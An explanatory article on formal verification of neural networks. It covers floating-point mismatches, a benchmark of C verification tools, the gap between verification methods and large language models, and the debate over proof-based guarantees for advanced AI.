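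Both studies deliberately looked for problems, and ordinary networks seem less sensitive, at least for counterexamples. Manino and colleagues translated networks from the 2022 competition into C code and reran the known counterexamples. For 206 of the 208 false properties, at least one known counterexample still worked. For the other two, none of the 11 known counterexamples worked. Proofs have no equally simple test, because they could fail on any of infinitely many inputs.

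In earlier years, the competition's rules let a counterexample miss the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must meet the conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it using a fixed version of the software. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that for inputs this close to the boundary, the verdict may depend on the software that runs the network.

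### Verifying the code itself

The gap disappears if the verifier analyses the program that will run, with its exact order of operations and its rounding. General bug-finding tools for C programs can do this in principle. Many turn the program into a formula for a SAT or SMT solver. For floating-point numbers, this usually means bit-blasting, which again produces large circuits.

Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 small C programs. The simplest compute one mathematical function, such as a logarithm, and the largest are whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. About half of the properties are true. The researchers knew the answer for most programs because they had tried every 32-bit input or built the program to have a certain property. For networks from the 2022 competition, they relied on its proofs. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

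| Tool | Correct | Incorrect | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools answered 11 percent of the problems correctly and 3 percent incorrectly. Nearly all the errors were false alarms. Only PeSCo reported false properties as proved, which it did ten times, all on networks built from SAT formulas.

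Many false alarms came from programs that call C's standard math library, whose functions the tools often do not model properly. When Manino and colleagues supplied the source code of these functions, CBMC and Pinaka lost almost all their incorrect verdicts and few of their correct ones.

Size was the bigger obstacle. The average tool solved 42 percent of the problems with a single layer of two to ten values, but less than 10 percent in every category with whole networks. The control networks from the 2022 competition have no more than a few hundred neurons, but only CBMC returned any verdicts on the 296 programs that contain them, 80 in all.

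Progress has been uneven. ESBMC, which all five researchers help to develop, solved 162 problems in its 2024 version. The 2025 version solved 231 but made ten errors, and the 2026 version made no errors but solved only 114. The benchmark has still been useful, because its first release exposed a bug in an earlier version of ESBMC that had caused most of 295 wrong answers.

For now, a user has to choose between a proof about an idealised network of realistic size and a proof about the actual code of a tiny network. Quantized networks avoid much of this problem because integer arithmetic is exact once the rounding rule is known.

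### The distance to language models

VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, is small by the standards of language models. Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, over 7,000 times as many. Developers of the leading closed models do not publish parameter counts.

The gap is wider for transformers, the architecture behind language models. The two networks in the competition's main transformer benchmark have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers. Their designers kept them small and replaced one of the usual operations to make verification feasible. The properties to be verified allow each pixel to change by only 1/255.

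The largest language model in recent verification work is GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters that is much older than Kimi K2. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a bounding method to GPT-2 to check whether the predicted next token, or word piece, stays the same when the numbers that represent the input text change slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. It multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2, because tests found wrong certificates with a factor of 1.5 but none with a factor of 2. Since the factor was chosen by testing, the result is plausible but not proven.

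Users would want a guarantee for every text someone might type, rather than for small changes in these numbers. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 4 × 10^37 texts of eight tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model would, in the worst case, have to try every one. A verifier that analyses the weights doesn't have this limit, just as a SAT solver doesn't need to try all 2^1000 inputs of a BNN. But no published method does this for a large language model. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness.

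The competition's language benchmark shows what is feasible today. One of its tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies. The verifiers check only the small network. Each property covers a box around the numbers for one sentence and several rewordings of it. The box contains many points that match no sentence, and it may leave out other rewordings. Across this task and a similar one about medical questions, 418 of the 1,080 properties were true.

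### The dispute over guarantees for advanced AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) nevertheless argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control systems more intelligent than people. They propose having an AI help write a simpler program, along with a proof that the program meets human requirements, rather than verifying a giant network weight by weight. A small, trusted checker would then confirm the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it.

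*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes what such a proof would need. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Proving that a system prevents harm requires a world model, but proving local robustness does not, because local robustness concerns only the network's own answers.

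Critics doubt that anyone can supply those descriptions. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, and that the most serious threats from AI are too complex to model in enough detail. Harm often depends on facts outside the system. The same answer about a toxic chemical may help a doctor treat a patient or help someone poison another person, so a condition that covers only the question and answer cannot distinguish the two cases. Adding the user's intentions and later actions to the model would require a theory of human behaviour that nobody has.

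Dalrymple and colleagues accept that world models will be imperfect, so their framework allows for uncertainty in the model and for guarantees that limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. This approach works best for narrow systems. Engineers can model how an aircraft moves well enough to prove useful facts about a collision-avoidance controller, and they can measure the remaining error in flight tests. No comparable model exists for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, and a probability calculated from a poor model would give false confidence.

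The two sides disagree less about software, where the specification can refer to the program itself. A language model wrote Vibecheck, which offers some support for Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation that AI will make verification easier, but Vibecheck came without a proof that it is correct.
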